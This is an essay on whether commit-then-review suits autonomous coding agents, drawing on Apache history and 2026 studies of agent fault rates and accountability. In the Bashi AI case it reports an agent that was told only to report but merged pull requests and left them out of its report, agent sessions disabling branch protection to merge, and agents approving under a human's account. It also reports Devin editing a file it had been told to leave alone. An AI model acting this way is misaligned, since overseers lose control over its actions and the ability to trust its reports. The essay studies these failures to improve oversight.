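# Whether commit-then-review can work for autonomous coding agents

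## How commit-then-review works and what it depends on

Under commit-then-review, a trusted developer adds a change to the shared code first, and colleagues review it afterwards. The volunteers who built the Apache web server adopted this rule in 1998, and some open-source projects still allow it for part of their work. The more common rule is review before merge, which keeps a change out until someone other than its author approves it.

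Programmers keep shared code in a repository, which stores every change along with its author and date. The main branch is the version of the code from which a project makes its releases. Merging a change means adding it to that branch, and "commit" in commit-then-review is an older word for the same thing. A committer is someone the project has given the right to merge. Reverting a change means merging a new one that undoes it.

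A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, tests and submits code changes with little or no step-by-step direction. After someone gives it a task, such as fixing a reported bug, it edits files in its own copy of the repository, runs the tests and edits again if they fail. It then usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can check before it merges. The repository's owners may require a person to approve the request, let software merge it once the tests pass, or give the agent's account the same merge rights as a human committer's. In the last two cases, a change can land before anyone has read it. If people review it afterwards, the process is commit-then-review with an agent as the committer.

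### The procedure

Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2000), in *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development*, describe how the rule ran at Apache, whose developers lived far apart and rarely met:

1. A developer edits a private copy of the source, tests the change on their own server and commits it.
2. The version control system, the software that manages the repository, mails a summary to a list, together with the "diff", the exact lines added and removed.
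3. The core developers, all of whom are responsible for reading that list, look at the change. So does anyone else who has subscribed.
4. A reader who sees a problem replies, and the author or someone else fixes the change or reverts it.

An objection can be a passing comment or a veto. According to the glossary of the Apache Software Foundation, which now oversees Apache projects, any committer can veto a code change on stated technical grounds. Nobody can outvote a veto, and if the change has already been committed, someone has to revert it, preferably the person who made the change.

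In *Apache process*, a message to the developers of the Python language, a committer named Stein (1999) said commit-then-review worked because the diffs themselves arrived by email. He doubted that it would work if people had to fetch them. Replies came quickly. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, studied the mail archives of six large projects, four of which had records of commit-then-review. When a merged change got a reply, the first one came a median of 1.9 to 4.0 hours after the merge, depending on the project. Only 2 to 3 percent of the issues surfaced after more than a week.

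Review before merge has much the same steps in a different order. The author posts the change, reviewers comment, the author revises, and the merge comes last. The two rules differ most when nobody reviews a change. Rigby and colleagues also counted the proposed patches that drew no reply, which ranged from 3 percent on Subversion to 66 percent on FreeBSD. Those patches could do no damage because they had never entered the code, whereas under commit-then-review a change that nobody reads has already been merged and stays in the code.

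Because of that difference, the software company Stackable chose review before merge. Its decision record, *ADR003* (2020), lists releasing only reviewed code as one aim. With commit-then-review, the company would have had to track which changes someone had reviewed, and an unreviewed one could still have ended up in a release. It accepted that quick fixes would become harder and that pull requests might go stale while they waited for review.

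### Why Apache developers chose it

Apache began in February 1995 with a strict form of review before merge. Developers mailed patches to one another and voted on them. A patch needed three votes in favour and no veto, according to *Development Process Evolution*, a slide by Roy Fielding, a core developer from the start. In 1996 the group moved its code into CVS, an early version control system. By then, according to *Replication 1996*, another of his slides, separate voting and building had hindered progress, and conflicts between patches had led to delay and "bickering". The developers now allowed changes without prior review between big releases and kept review for beta testing. *Process Evolution* (Fielding, 1997) dates the return of voting to January 1997.

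Commit-then-review was the next attempt. *The Apache HTTP Server Project*, a talk from October 1998 (Fielding, 1998), includes a slide titled *Commit-then-Review 1998*. The slide lists the problems as "fragmentation of primary developer time", "disjunct between reviews and working time" and "imbalance of contributions", and the remedy as "lazy consensus when consensus is likely". Lazy consensus means that a group treats silence as agreement.

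The slide is terse, but the working conditions that Mockus and colleagues describe fill in most of it. Everyone was a volunteer, and nobody could give the project large blocks of time. Suppose a developer had a free Saturday and wrote a fix. Under the voting rule the fix waited until three other people had found a free hour of their own, by which time the author was back at work on something else. Committing first let each person write, and read, whenever they had the time. (The "imbalance" is harder to interpret; it may mean that a few people were doing most of the work.)

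Fielding argued for commit-then-review because waiting for approval delayed changes that colleagues would probably have approved anyway. He did not claim that reviewing changes later catches more faults. The Apache Software Foundation warns in its glossary that commit-then-review may let more bugs through, because nobody is obliged to review. On all four projects where Rigby and colleagues could compare the two rules, discussion after a merge finished sooner and raised fewer issues than discussion before one.

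### Where projects drew the line

Rigby and colleagues classified the review policies of 25 projects. Nine allowed commit-then-review, and all nine also used review before merge for some of their changes. Because projects have nearly always combined the two, it is useful to look at which changes each project reviewed before merging and which it reviewed after.

Stein reported that Apache developers committed bug fixes, documentation and minor improvements directly, but were supposed to discuss large changes first. Before merging Expat, a component for reading XML files, he asked the group and dealt with the issues it raised. Early in version 2.0's development, however, even large changes went in unreviewed, and Stein expected the project to switch to reviewing changes before committing them as it moved towards a release. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Different Development Modes* also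 describes using commit-then-review on the main line until a release approaches.

Apache Thrift, a toolkit that lets programs in different languages exchange data, has a draft policy that lets a committer merge a small change he believes will be uncontroversial. The others are "free to yell at him" when they are notified of the change. Larger or trickier changes go to the community before they are merged.

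The Solr search engine project bases its review rules on the kind of change as well as its size. Apache Solr's *Commit Policy* lets committers merge typo corrections, documentation, extra tests and trivial bug fixes at will, though a bug fix should include a test that fails without it. New functionality should preferably wait for review, because it adds interfaces that are hard to remove once other people's programs rely on them. If nobody responds within a reasonable time, a committer who is comfortable with the new interface may merge it anyway. Changes to Solr's internals need review by at least one other knowledgeable person before they are merged. Later guidelines for Apache Lucene/Solr, which cover Solr and its parent project together, list commit-then-review as the official policy but note that in practice colleagues review most code beforehand. According to these guidelines, there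 is "a very low bar" for what counts as a review, but a high bar for becoming a committer makes up for it.

FreeBSD's *Cross Repo Commit Policy*, last modified in August 2026, covers developers of the operating system who work outside their usual area. Anyone may make an obvious small change, such as fixing a typo or a broken build, in any of the project's repositories. The larger or more complex the change, the more important it is to wait for explicit approval.

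Under each of these policies, the committer judges which kind of review a change needs, and nobody checks that judgment before the merge. The Mozilla developer froydnj (2014), in *on code review and commit policies*, wondered whether people who write patches can make that judgment about their own work. He liked the test used by the developers of GDB, a debugging tool, which treats a change as obvious if the person who most hates your work could find no fault with it.

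### The five conditions

Together, these texts suggest that commit-then-review depends on five conditions: earned trust, personal accountability, small changes, low volume and easy rollback. The list is a synthesis of scattered statements, and no single text contains all of it. Stein's message comes closest and mentions all but low volume.

Limiting commit rights to trusted developers reduces the number of faults before anyone reviews the code. Apache's core group admitted people who had contributed for an extended period, usually more than six months, after a nomination and a vote. According to Stein, members also considered whether a candidate's temperament suited the group. Rigby and colleagues found similar seniority across the projects they measured, where the median author of a change discussed after merge had been around for 558 to 1,269 days, compared with 275 to 564 days for changes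 discussed before merge. Committers are also trusted to judge which changes can skip review. Froydnj describes commit rights under such a rule as recognition of taste and competence, with the expectation that the holder knows when to ask for a second opinion. A skilled programmer who lacks that humility would be a bad fit.

Personal accountability gives committers a reason to be careful and gives everyone else a person to go to. FreeBSD requires committers to accept feedback on both process and content. Apache prefers that authors revert their own vetoed changes, which leaves the repair to the person who caused the problem and understands the change best. Thrift's line about yelling, though presumably a joke, describes a real sanction. Stein called the arrangement a social contract based on mutual respect, and no technical restrictions enforced it.

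When changes are small, a busy colleague can read them in full. In the projects that Rigby and colleagues studied, the median change discussed after merge was 12 to 35 lines long. Project policies also called for changes that were independent and complete, so that a reader did not have to separate a bug fix from a reformatting of the same file. *non blocking continuous code reviews*, a 2026 talk, describes a human team that tracked its work on a board with one ticket per feature, which put pressure on its members to keep features small.

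Low volume lets readers read every commit, but it is the condition with the least support in the texts. Projects rarely mention it, probably because they rarely had to. Mockus and colleagues report that only four to six of Apache's core group were active in a typical week, and the totals from Rigby and colleagues work out to about nine commits a day over nearly ten years. FreeBSD, with many more people, had nearly ninety a day, so "low" must mean low relative to the number of readers.

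One Apache developer feared that commit-then-review would decay into "commit-then-whatever". Rigby and colleagues found some evidence against this. On Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD, months with more commits also had more reviews, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. But the researchers could count only replies, and only 6 to 8 percent of commits on those projects got one. Developers customarily replied only when they had something to add, so most of the commits without replies may well have been reviewed and approved, but some may not have been read at all. Nobody can tell from the archives which were which, and the developers couldn't tell at the time either. This is the bookkeeping problem that put Stackable off.

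Easy rollback limits the damage from a mistake once someone has found it. Stein could change any part of Apache, and about twenty other people could easily revert his changes. FreeBSD's default after a mistake is to back the change out immediately, then review it more formally as appropriate. Solr's caution about new interfaces follows the same reasoning, since a change that is hard to withdraw should be reviewed early. The switch to review first before a release is also consistent with this. Between releases, a fault was mostly in code that developers and testers were running, so a revert repaired nearly all the damage. After a release, a revert repaired less because the fault was also on other people's servers.

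### How the conditions support one another

The conditions depend on each other, so it is risky to judge them separately. If changes are small and few, somebody can read every one soon after it is committed. Early review keeps reverts easy, because little later work has been built on the faulty change. Trust and accountability reduce the number of reverts needed and discourage people from passing off large changes as small. Trunk Based Development's *Committing straight to the trunk*, a guide to working on one main branch, describes a similar combination of conditions in teams that merge directly, which tend to be small, know what each member is doing, have a fast build and revert a breakage at once.

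Two of the conditions can also conflict, because splitting the same work into smaller pieces creates more pieces to review. The Lucene/Solr guidelines discourage long runs of tiny commits, though they describe this as a matter of taste. The deciding factor is whether people have enough time to read everything merged in a day.

An invented team makes the arithmetic concrete. Ten engineers each spend an hour a day reading merged changes, and one reading takes ten minutes. The number of readings they can do in a day is

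$$\frac{10 \text{ engineers} \times 60 \text{ minutes}}{10 \text{ minutes per reading}} = 60.$$

The team merges 40 changes a day, all written by people. Reading each one once takes 400 of the 600 available minutes, so someone reads every change the day it is merged, and 200 minutes remain for second readings or an occasional long change. When a reader notices a fault, at most about a day's merges have been added on top of it.

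Spare review capacity depends on the size of the changes as much as on their number. If changes grow until each takes 15 minutes to review, the team can review exactly 40 a day, which is as many as it merges. At 20 minutes each, it can review only 30, so ten changes a day go unreviewed even though the team is merging no more often than before. By the end of a five-day week, the main branch contains 50 unreviewed changes, and other people have started to build on them.

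## What a track record shows about an agent

A project decides whom to trust with commit rights by watching people work. A newcomer submits patches, committers review them, and after some months the committers have seen enough to guess what the newcomer's next patch will be like.

That guess assumes that the next patch will come from the same person, with much the same habits, and that a newcomer who asked before touching a risky file last month will ask again. It also assumes that one committer's blind spots are mostly their own, so a bad appointment exposes the project to only one person's mistakes. People seldom state these assumptions because they usually hold for humans, but each needs checking for an agent.

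Reviewers already seem to treat human and AI authors differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human and AI-authored pull requests, and 64.9 percent said they initially trusted the AI-authored ones less. Respondents said that for AI-authored pull requests they gave less weight to the author's track record and more to the prompter's expertise and to whether the change was limited in size. What they reported may differ from what they do. Giving less weight to track record would be a departure from past practice, since *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) notes that an author's standing has long helped to explain which contributions GitHub projects accept.

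### How often agent merges need fixing

The most direct record of an agent's work is the share of its merged changes that turned out to be faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) measured this through follow-up fixes, which are later changes that repair a fault introduced by a specific merged change. The study covered 6,774 merged pull requests from agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and 5,044 from humans, all in popular open-source repositories.

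They first searched for pull requests labelled as fixes that merged in the same repository within 30 days of an earlier one and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that almost every change touches. Editing the same file doesn't show that one change fixed the other, so two of the researchers independently read 50 pairs and judged whether the later change repaired the specific problem the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the other 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked new samples of its answers and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs it had marked as direct fixes.

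Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix and 4.5 percent had a verified one. The human data stop in June 2025. Up to then, 3.68 percent of agent merges needed a verified fix, against 2.34 percent of human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so agents may have been barely worse than people or more than twice as bad. The percentages are probably too low for both groups, because the method misses repairs that came after 30 days, touched other files or formed part of a larger change.

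A project could accept a somewhat higher fault rate if it knew at merge time which changes to worry about. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent merges that later needed a fix with those that did not, looking at time under review, review activity, number of commits and how much was rewritten after the first version. The two groups were nearly identical, though the faulty merges had received slightly less review. Within repositories, however, the number of commits did stand out. Among pull requests touching the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A high commit count is worth watching for, but it will seldom help because the median agent pull request had only one to four commits, depending on the product.

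All these merges date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they describe agents now more than a year old. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied newer commits, made between May 2025 and May 2026 in 182 repositories. They followed each added line until a later commit changed or removed it, and classified the purpose of that commit. Agent lines changed at about the same overall rate as human lines (a ratio of 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but they received corrective changes at 1.49 times the human rate (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. The corrective ratio is close to the ratio for the older merges, even though one study counts lines and the other counts pull requests. It does not rule out recent improvement, because it pools the whole year.

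*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests and found a more favourable result. People and agents modified agent code at 0.83 times the rate of human code in the same repositories (0.75 to 0.93). The difference is significant when every pull request counts equally, but not when every line does, and there is no difference in the first two weeks under either weighting.

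More importantly for a track record, a modified line was not necessarily faulty. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) found that some lines disappear because a whole feature is removed and others because somebody revises them in place, and that counting every change as the same event obscures both. Agent code could easily change less often than human code and still need more repairs. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that bug fixes made up similar shares of the commits that modified each kind of code, 35.6 percent for agent code and 32.5 percent for human code. Their study therefore doesn't confirm that agent code has a higher fault rate, but it gives little reason to expect a lower one.

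Fix counts can also make agents look worse than they are. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers at one company opened a bug fix within seven days of an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. They also opened new features 4.8 points more often. The difference between the two figures is indistinguishable from zero, so the developers were simply busier. Takerngsaksiri's team guarded against this by having each pair judged on its content, but an agent that keeps returning to the same files may still find more of its own faults than a person would. The best current estimate seems to be a fault rate roughly one and a half times the human rate, though the evidence supports only a rough figure.

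### Which agent the record belongs to

That estimate pools several products. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared them on reverts within 90 days and found rates of 6.1 percent for Codex, 14.5 percent for Devin and 11.5 percent for people. The other three products were statistically indistinguishable from people. The order was different for verified fixes, with Codex highest of the five products at 5.5 percent and Devin at 3.7 percent. Users chose which product to give each task, so some of these differences probably reflect the tasks rather than the agents. A good record for agents as a group would still be of little use to a project deciding about one of them.

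Even under one product name, an agent is a changing combination of a model, its standing instructions, and a harness, the software that supplies the model with files and runs its tools. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared successive harness releases and found that those with a larger share of refactoring tended to solve fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.37). An update that nobody thinks of as a new agent may therefore come with a different success rate. The model can also change without the user choosing another one. On one benchmark, a fifth of the runs with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell back to the older Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal (Hua, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, 2026).

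Pull requests written by agents often don't name the agent. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) counted 27,842 pull requests from "silent" agents and 10,779 that disclosed the agent, all for infrastructure code (the files that configure servers and networks). The silent agents' work adds to the apparent record of whoever owns the account.

The opposite error, crediting an agent with a person's work, also occurs. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab audited 325 merged pull requests that their dataset credited to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1 percent of them, while a person had made some in 21.8 percent and all in 6.2 percent. An agent's record therefore partly reflects its supervisors' work, so the practitioners who looked to the prompter's expertise had good reason to do so. To keep a usable record, a project would have to log the model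 version, harness version, standing instructions and any human edits with every merge.

### Faults that every copy shares

Around twenty people could commit to Apache, and if one of them misunderstood how to release a lock, most of the others did not. A project that gives merge rights to an agent may run ten copies at once, all with the same model and usually the same instructions. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain library function closes its own database connections, every copy will leave connections open wherever it uses that function. Admitting the copies one at a time, as a project would admit people, gives no protection because they all have the same fault.

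A fault in the harness can also affect more than one model. Hua mentions a quality problem in Claude Code that affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A team that had kept the older model as a fallback would have gained nothing from it during those days.

Shared faults also make a clean record weaker evidence than it looks. A hundred clean merges count as a hundred observations only if each could have gone wrong separately. When an agent makes the same edit in a hundred places, it is likely to be right in all of them or wrong in all of them. Gurov ran into this problem with lines of code, which tend to arrive and disappear together: nine of fifteen effects looked significant only while the analysis treated the lines as independent. (The same clustering affects what a random sample of merges can catch.)

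Every team that uses a given version of an agent is testing the same agent, so the teams could in principle pool their records. A hundred teams would gather in a day what one team gathers in a hundred days, whereas no human committer can work in a hundred projects at once. But results vary with the project. Xia and Miller found that the rate at which agent lines changed, relative to human lines, differed widely between repositories. This relative rate was about 6 percent higher for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, though such projects may well differ in other ways too. A pooled record would put an upper bound on the average fault rate across all the teams, but each team would still have to find out whether its own repository had an unusually high rate.

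### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a team reads an agent's merged changes and finds no serious fault. How low a fault rate may it infer? Let $p$ be the share of changes that contain a serious fault, and let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer who reads a faulty change notices the fault. One reading then turns up a fault with probability $pd$, and $n$ readings of different changes all turn up nothing with probability $(1-pd)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

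$$(1-pd)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

To show that the rate of serious faults is below 1 in 1,000 when reviewers notice half of them, the team needs $3/(0.001 \times 0.5) = 6{,}000$ clean readings. The hypothetical team of ten engineers could do 60 readings a day and finish in 100 days, provided the agent merged at least 60 changes a day and the engineers read nothing else. Having two people read each change independently would take longer. Together they would notice 75 percent of the faults, which lowers the number of changes needed to 4,000 but raises the number of readings to 8,000.

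If reviewers notice only a quarter of serious faults, the requirement doubles from 6,000 readings to 12,000. If they instead find a single serious fault along the way, it rises from 6,000 to about 9,500. A target of one serious fault per 1,000 merges is not especially demanding, because at 40 merges a day it allows one every 25 days.

Ordinary faults are easier to learn about because they are common enough to show up in the first week. But a team would still need roughly 2,500 merges each from its agent and its people to find out whether the agent was worse. That many would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 3.68 versus 2.34 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

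No human committer ever passed such a test. Everyone at Apache together made only about nine commits a day, or some 1,600 in the six months for which a candidate usually contributed. Apache could still rely on a candidate's record because it was never the only evidence. The existing committers knew from long experience that someone who has been careful for six months tends to stay careful, and they knew that one volunteer merging a few changes a week could do only limited harm. A project has much less experience with agents, and an agent merges far more changes, so the project has to rely more on the statistics.

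### Whether a record can pass to the next version

According to the dates in Hua, Anthropic published its system cards (the reports that accompany a new model) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026 and for Opus 5.5 on September 22, 60 days later. If the team had read 60 changes every day, including weekends, it would have had 3,600 clean readings of Opus 5, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 600. If a new version starts with an empty record, a team that always upgrades will never reach 1 in 1,000 at that pace.

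The best evidence for letting a track record carry over from one model to the next comes from a temporary loss of access to Fable 5. In June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off access for 19 days, and most users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. When Fable 5 was available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (interval −1.4 to +4.3), and the share reverted within 30 days was the same (−0.4 to +0.4). Across five ordinary upgrades in 2026, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points and the rate of failed automatic checks by +0.3, neither significantly. On measures like these, one model's record was a good guide to the next model's.

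But these measures are coarse. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95 percent of their own, and the median time to merge was under half an hour whichever model they used. Such a merge shows only that the developer was satisfied. Hua also suspects that the developers mostly gave agents tasks that the older model could already do, in which case the comparison hardly tested the newer one. And an interval of 0.4 percentage points either way can't rule out four extra reverts per thousand merges, so the rate of serious faults could rise from 1 to 5 in 1,000 without showing up in these data.

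A compromise is to give old readings partial credit. If each counts as half a new one, the 3,600 readings of Opus 5 count as 1,800 when Opus 5.5 arrives, and collecting the remaining 4,200 takes 70 days. That is still longer than Opus 5 was the newest Opus model. One half is an arbitrary weight, and old readings should presumably count for more after a minor release than after a new model.

A team can have a new version of an agent repeat old tasks whose outcomes are already known, which it cannot do with a person. The team can then see whether the new version repeats the previous version's faults, and whether it fails where the previous version succeeded. Good results would justify giving the new version some credit, though they cannot reveal kinds of fault that the old tasks never provoked.

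The other option is to stay on the old version and keep its track record, which works only while the vendor still offers that version. Fable 5 had been out for three days when the directive arrived, and its share of the affected developers' pull requests fell from 82.3 percent to 0.9 percent.

### Knowing when to ask

Nearly everything so far concerns the quality of the changes. A committer also needs to recognise which changes to hold back for discussion, and pull request records contain little about this. When every change goes up for approval, the agent doesn't have to decide which ones to ask about. Human newcomers work under the same process, but their colleagues also see the questions they ask along the way and form a view from those.

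A team could gather this evidence before granting merge rights. For each pull request, the agent would state whether it would have merged the change directly or asked first, and reviewers would mark the cases in which it should have asked. The record would grow slowly. If the agent should ask about one change in twenty, 6,000 changes would contain only 300 tests of this judgement, and even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 1 percent on its failure rate in such cases. Real records may contain fewer of these cases because people hand over work selectively. A survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which Hua cites, found that they mostly gave Claude tasks that were low-stakes and easy to check.

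Following instructions is separate from writing good code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a pull request in which Devin modified a file it should have left alone. The maintainer told it not to edit the file, but the next revision still contained edits, so the maintainer repeated the instruction. The same maintainer later merged another of Devin's pull requests in that project with hardly any discussion. The study presents this as a sign that developers and agents adapt to each other, although across all its repositories the chance of a merge did not differ significantly between earlier and later periods. A smooth merge is evidence that the code was acceptable, but unless the agent had an instruction it might have broken, the merge is not evidence that it follows instructions.

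A project also can't assume that more capable models will be better at following instructions, so it makes sense to keep separate records of faults in the code and breaches of instructions. Part of the second record is easier to compile, because software can compare the changed files with the permitted ones at every merge. For this kind of breach, the detection rate is close to 1 and nobody has to spend ten minutes reading. Better still, the repository can refuse the merge. Apache left such limits to mutual respect, but a project with an agent committer can enforce them and rely on trust only for instructions that a file list can't express, such as a request to leave an interface's behaviour unchanged.

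## Who answers for an agent's merge

When a person merges a faulty change, the name on the commit identifies someone who can explain the change, repair it, learn from the mistake and bear the consequences. Suppose an Apache developer's fix makes the server leak memory. A colleague can ask her what the fix was for, and she will probably repair it herself. She will also remember the mistake and look for leaks next time. She loses an evening and faces some embarrassment on the mailing list, and if she kept making such mistakes she might lose her commit rights.

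Projects never had to arrange these four things separately, because one person did them all. An agent can do some of them, but a project has to find somebody else to do the rest.

### Asking, repairing and learning

An agent is easier to reach than a volunteer because it replies within seconds at any hour, but the quality of its reply depends on what it can still look up. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which Manji directed many Claude Code sessions in parallel at Bashi AI, the London startup where he is technical lead. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after about 30 days. A new session asked about an older merge has only the code, the commit message and any surviving notes. It can work out a plausible reason for the change, but that may not be the original reason. People also forget their reasons, and they leave. Most questions about Apache commits came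 within hours, when a transcript would still exist, so losing transcripts matters mainly for faults that surface late.

An agent's account of its work can also be incomplete. On August 19, an agent in a research session at Bashi AI had explicit instructions to report and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team found out from a routine query, because the agent's report had not mentioned these actions.

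Agents do better at repairs. In the pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, 69.6 percent of the verified fixes to agent merges came from the same agent. But someone still has to notice the fault and make sure it gets repaired. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that a related problem be fixed first. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and both changes were merged through the lead's account although the condition had not been met. The engineer later opened one of the fixes personally.

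Agents learn differently from people because a later session knows about a mistake only if someone gives it a record. Bashi AI wrote corrections into files for later sessions to read. This has an advantage over human memory, since one note can reach every future session, whereas the Apache developer's lesson stays with her. But a session has to receive the file and follow it, and the research session that ignored its instructions gave the team good reason not to depend on text alone. Of the 45 standing corrections that the team wrote between September 21 and October 8, 35 existed only as text. Software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. A model helped with this classification and nobody repeated it independently, so the exact split is uncertain.

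A merge script relied on a summary status on GitHub and wrongly treated four changes as having passed their tests. The team wrote a rule against recording a merge as passed without looking up the required test, and also changed the script to look up that test itself. Because the script now enforces the check, the mistake is hard to repeat even in a session where the agent has never read the rule.

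### Who bears the cost

An agent doesn't lose free time or standing among its colleagues when it merges faulty code. Its vendor could bear the cost of a fault instead, but the contracts mostly assign it to the customer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. All nine gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for its correctness and consequences. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate the output, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's terms cap its total liability at what the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. Replit and Cursor require users to cover the company's losses from certain claims. OpenAI protects some enterprise customers against claims over output, but not if they have disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

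According to Treude, these terms treat delegating work to an agent as using a tool. A user has the same responsibility after accepting one suggested line as after letting an agent plan and make a long series of changes. He considers this coherent when a person supervises the agent closely, but less clearly adequate when the agent works alone. The terms also settle responsibility only between vendor and customer, so if the customer is a company, they do not determine which of its employees should have caught the fault.

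It would be hard to show afterwards that a user had tried to check an agent's changes. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares vendors' terms with their product documentation, using 121 archived documents. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions. Cursor also offers a product that evaluates pull requests against criteria the user has set once, and approves those below a chosen level of risk. The approval looks the same whether a person or the product made the judgement. In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show that the user had done the checking the terms require.

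The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its findings concern what vendors document rather than what teams do. Claims that something is undocumented are also easy to get wrong, and readers who rechecked the original eight refuted five. But the evidence for the mismatch at Cursor is text that the company published.

Farrag and Saber connect responsibility for an agent's actions with what the researcher Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent. A company can always find an employee to blame for an agent's merge, but blaming that employee makes other engineers more careful only if the employee could have acted differently.

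### When an agent uses a person's account

The Bashi AI case shows how a project can lose track of that employee while following its own rules. The company's product reads confidential financial documents for credit funds, and prospective clients wanted proof that the company protected those documents. It was therefore preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of a company's controls. As evidence that it controlled changes to its software, it planned to show that someone other than the author had approved each one.

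The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers, and no agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's agent sessions used his login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the settings that protected the main branch. When an engineer opened a pull request, one of these sessions reviewed it, checked that the tests had passed and approved it in Manji's name. Another session usually merged it.

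Manji analysed all 786 pull requests merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and attributed 84 percent of them to agents. Explicit markers identified 229 of these. He attributed the other 428 to agents because they came from his account, and surviving transcripts showed that an agent session had opened 330 of the 342 he could check.

He then recomputed the approval check from GitHub's records, without assuming that GitHub had enforced it. A merge passed if it met two conditions:

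- Someone other than the author had approved the exact final revision before the merge, and that approval still stood.
- The required tests had started, finished and passed on that same revision before the merge.

The results, leaving out 63 routine updates by a dependency bot, were as follows.

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Passed the recomputed check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 103 |
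| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from October 3, all branches | 273 | 267 |
| Enforced, from October 3, main branch only | 263 | 263 |

During setup, administrators could merge without approval and usually did. In the transition period, agent sessions repeatedly turned the protection off, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure for security work. On September 29, for example, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. The four merges that the script wrongly recorded as passing also happened in this period.

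The six failures after October 3 all happened on one day. A session had a chain of pull requests, each built on the one before, and merged seven of them into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so six approvals no longer matched the code, and the tests on the new versions started only after the merges. The merges broke no rule, because the company's control covered only the main and production branches. The combined change received a fresh approval and passed its tests before it reached the main branch.

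From October 3, then, every merge to the main branch had a valid approval. But on 71 of the 263 merges, or 27 percent, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. GitHub displayed these as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. On 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried an agent marker.

GitHub records which account approved which revision and when, and the transcripts show which session issued the command. Neither shows who decided that the change was acceptable. Manji made some of those decisions himself and told a session to pass them on, and he left others to the sessions. He kept no note of which were which, so nobody can now tell who decided on each of the 71 merges, though a person may well have decided on some of them.

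The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but they aren't a clean comparison group of human-reviewed merges either, because one of the two engineers reported that agents read the diffs, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. That engineer checked the agents' findings, decided whether to approve and usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line".

Manji studied his own three-person team. He chose which incidents to record, managed both of the engineers he surveyed and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. The enforced period lasted only two weeks, so we can't infer from this case how often this happens elsewhere. It does show that a record can satisfy a two-person rule on every merge without showing whether two people were involved.

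### What the logs of other projects leave out

In larger datasets, people seem to have kept control of merging. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed 29,585 pull requests from five coding tools, most of them from mid-2025. It counted the author of the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged as the approver. Agents initiated at least 96 percent of the pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people initiated at least 95.6 percent with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Automated accounts made only 54 of the merges, or 0.24 percent.

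In 33 of those 54 cases, a person had reviewed the change and a bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review. Some of these may have been merged because a person had set GitHub to merge anything that passed its tests, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as an upper limit on the number of merges that agents decided alone.

That limit holds only if humans made the merges recorded under human accounts. Chung and Hassan identified agents by GitHub's bot label and by words such as "copilot" in the account name. Their method would probably have classed nearly every merge at Bashi AI as human. After September 28, Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges that did not come from the dependency bot, and agent sessions issued the command for at least 262 of them. The 0.24 percent is better read as the share of merges made under a recognisably automated name. The same problem may partly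 explain why people appear to have initiated almost all the pull requests from OpenAI's tools.

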